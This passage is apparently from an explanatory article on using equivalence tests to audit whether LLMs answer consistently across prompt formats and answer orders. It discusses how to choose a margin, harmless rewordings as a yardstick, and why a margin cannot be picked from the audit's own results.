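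DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, a small model, scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts on a recent 77-question test (P = 0.010). This was the only significant result among the eight models, and it would not have been significant after Holm's correction, whose first cut-off is 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Ku repeated the experiment with 1,037 questions from ten older tests. The same model scored 63%, 62% and 63% (P = 0.62), so the 17-point difference did not recur.

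Ku also ran equivalence tests on the larger set, with a margin of 2 points. Each model had nine tests, which compared every pair of prompts on all the questions and on each of the two question types.

| Model | Plain question | Expert instructions | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
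| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |

QwQ-32B's averages are almost identical across the prompts, but it failed more than half the tests because passing depends on the width of the interval as well as the estimate.

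When Ku shuffled the answer options, the small Llama model lost 130 correct answers and gained 129, and a difference test gave a P value of 1.0. But a quarter of the answers had changed between right and wrong, so the 90% interval for the change in accuracy extends about 2.6 points either way, which is too wide to fit inside the margin. Showing that this model is invariant within the margin would take about 5,350 questions. GPT-5 lost three correct answers and gained two, and its interval extends less than half a point either way.

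Ku attributes the small models' flips to randomness rather than to answer order. The repeated samples support this, since the Llama model gave the same answer all five times on only 45% of questions when nothing changed. Still, the paper's summary that prompts and answer order had "no meaningful effect" is too strong for the two small models, because their results are compatible both with no effect and with effects somewhat above 2 points.

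The strong models' results also have limits. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly has little room to change, but a choice between two similar kettles has no right answer that would keep the model's response the same across formats. The older tests were also published before the models' training data ended, and a model that has memorized a question may answer it the same way in any format.

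### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the margin and advise researchers to state it prominently and justify it. The best justification is usually the harm that an effect would do. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients who mark the intensity of their back pain on a 100-millimeter scale. They say they feel slightly better, instead of the same, when the difference reaches 9 millimeters, so a smaller difference arguably doesn't matter to them.

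For the shopping assistant, the harm might be lost sales, or customers buying a worse product than they otherwise would. The same drop in accuracy can mean very different harms. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the LSAT questions wrong in the plain format, so a 2-point drop would nearly triple its errors. For a model that gets 40% wrong, the same drop would increase errors by only a twentieth.

Testing within a strict margin is expensive, but less so with models than with people. Reducing the kettle margin from 2 points to half a point multiplies the sample by 16, to about 34,300 product pairs for one dimension with no true effect. Testing that many pairs costs about $410 at the Sonnet prices given earlier. A company therefore can't easily use cost to justify a wide margin for an automated audit.

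A margin can also be based on precedent. To show that two versions of a drug are equivalent, companies must usually place the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body between 0.80 and 1.25. The lower limit is 1/1.25, so the result doesn't depend on which version is the numerator. Those limits would be too wide for the kettles, because they would allow a product with a 50% share in one format to have anything from 40% to 62.5% in the other. But an audit can borrow the practice of setting the same limits for every company, so that none can negotiate a margin for its own product.

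A 2-point margin may be becoming a convention in AI research, since both the compression audit and Ku used it. A convention prevents researchers from picking a margin to suit their results, but it doesn't show that a 2-point effect is harmless.

When neither theory nor practical consequences suggest a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably rule out. With 100 participants per group, that is d = 0.41, or about 21 percentage points on an evenly split choice. This is reasonable for a psychologist reporting what a modest experiment can rule out, but in a certification audit it would reward the company for paying for a smaller sample, because less data would widen the margin.

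### Harmless rewordings as a yardstick

A margin could also be based on how much the system's answers shift after changes that nobody thinks should matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it called him "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each question, the difference is highly statistically significant.

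The dots may not explain all 7.8 points, because in one description of the experiment the second question also says "a great man" instead of "great". The researchers also used a setting that made the model's answers unusually random. Even so, the example shows why a test for any difference is of little use with a large sample, since it will eventually flag changes its user considers trivial.

Their solution is to test a new question against a whole family of harmless rewordings:

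1. The user lists versions that should count as the same question. For Fisher, these combined different titles, forms of his name and job descriptions.
2. The auditor samples some of these versions and estimates how often the model answers "yes" to each.
3. The auditor measures the gap between the new question's share and the closest of those shares.
4. The test reports a difference only if the gap exceeds a threshold, which depends on the spread of the family and the number of responses.

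In one run, the estimated shares for the harmless versions ranged from 90% to 100%, and the threshold was 8.5 points. The test rarely detected a difference when dots were added, but did so more often when the question called Fisher a geneticist, and more often still when the question called him a eugenicist. Collecting the responses for the whole experiment took about 100 hours on one specialized processor and cost about $200.

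This suits a user who wants to know whether a change of meaning has more influence than ordinary variation in wording. But it is a poor way to set the margin for a format certificate, because sensitivity to harmless rewordings is the fault the audit is meant to detect, and a more erratic assistant would get a wider margin. If the assistant's choice share varied by 10 points across trivial rewordings, a 9-point effect of price position would look normal.

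The rewordings are still useful for comparison. An auditor can report that moving the price has about as much effect as adding two dots to a name, while keeping the margin at 2 points. An auditor who wants to base the margin on such variation should take it from a different system, chosen before the audit.

### Margins calculated from the results

For the audit of 1,000 product pairs, the smallest margin at which TOST would have succeeded is about 2.7 points. The auditor can report that the data rule out effects larger than 2.7 points at the 5% level, but can't then adopt 2.7 points as the margin and issue a certificate. Every audit, even one of 50 choices, would pass at some margin, so no audit could fail if the margin were chosen from the results.

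Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call such figures exclusion bounds and don't treat them as proof of equivalence. They studied the effect of replacing an AI judge of research proposals with a newer version, which often gives different scores. One experiment tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would close the gap. Across 128 proposals, the gap narrowed by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded a change of 0.143 or more in either direction. In another experiment, with only 33 proposals, the exclusion bound was 0.427 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang call that result inconclusive because few people would accept so large an effect as negligible.

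A very tight bound can be persuasive even without a margin fixed in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether models can tell when researchers have altered their internal computation. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, the models scored 50.07%, and the data excluded an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. It is hard to think of a margin someone would have defended beforehand that is tighter than this. The 2.7-point bound for the kettles is above the margin the auditor had already chosen, so the assistant needs a larger audit before anyone can certify it.
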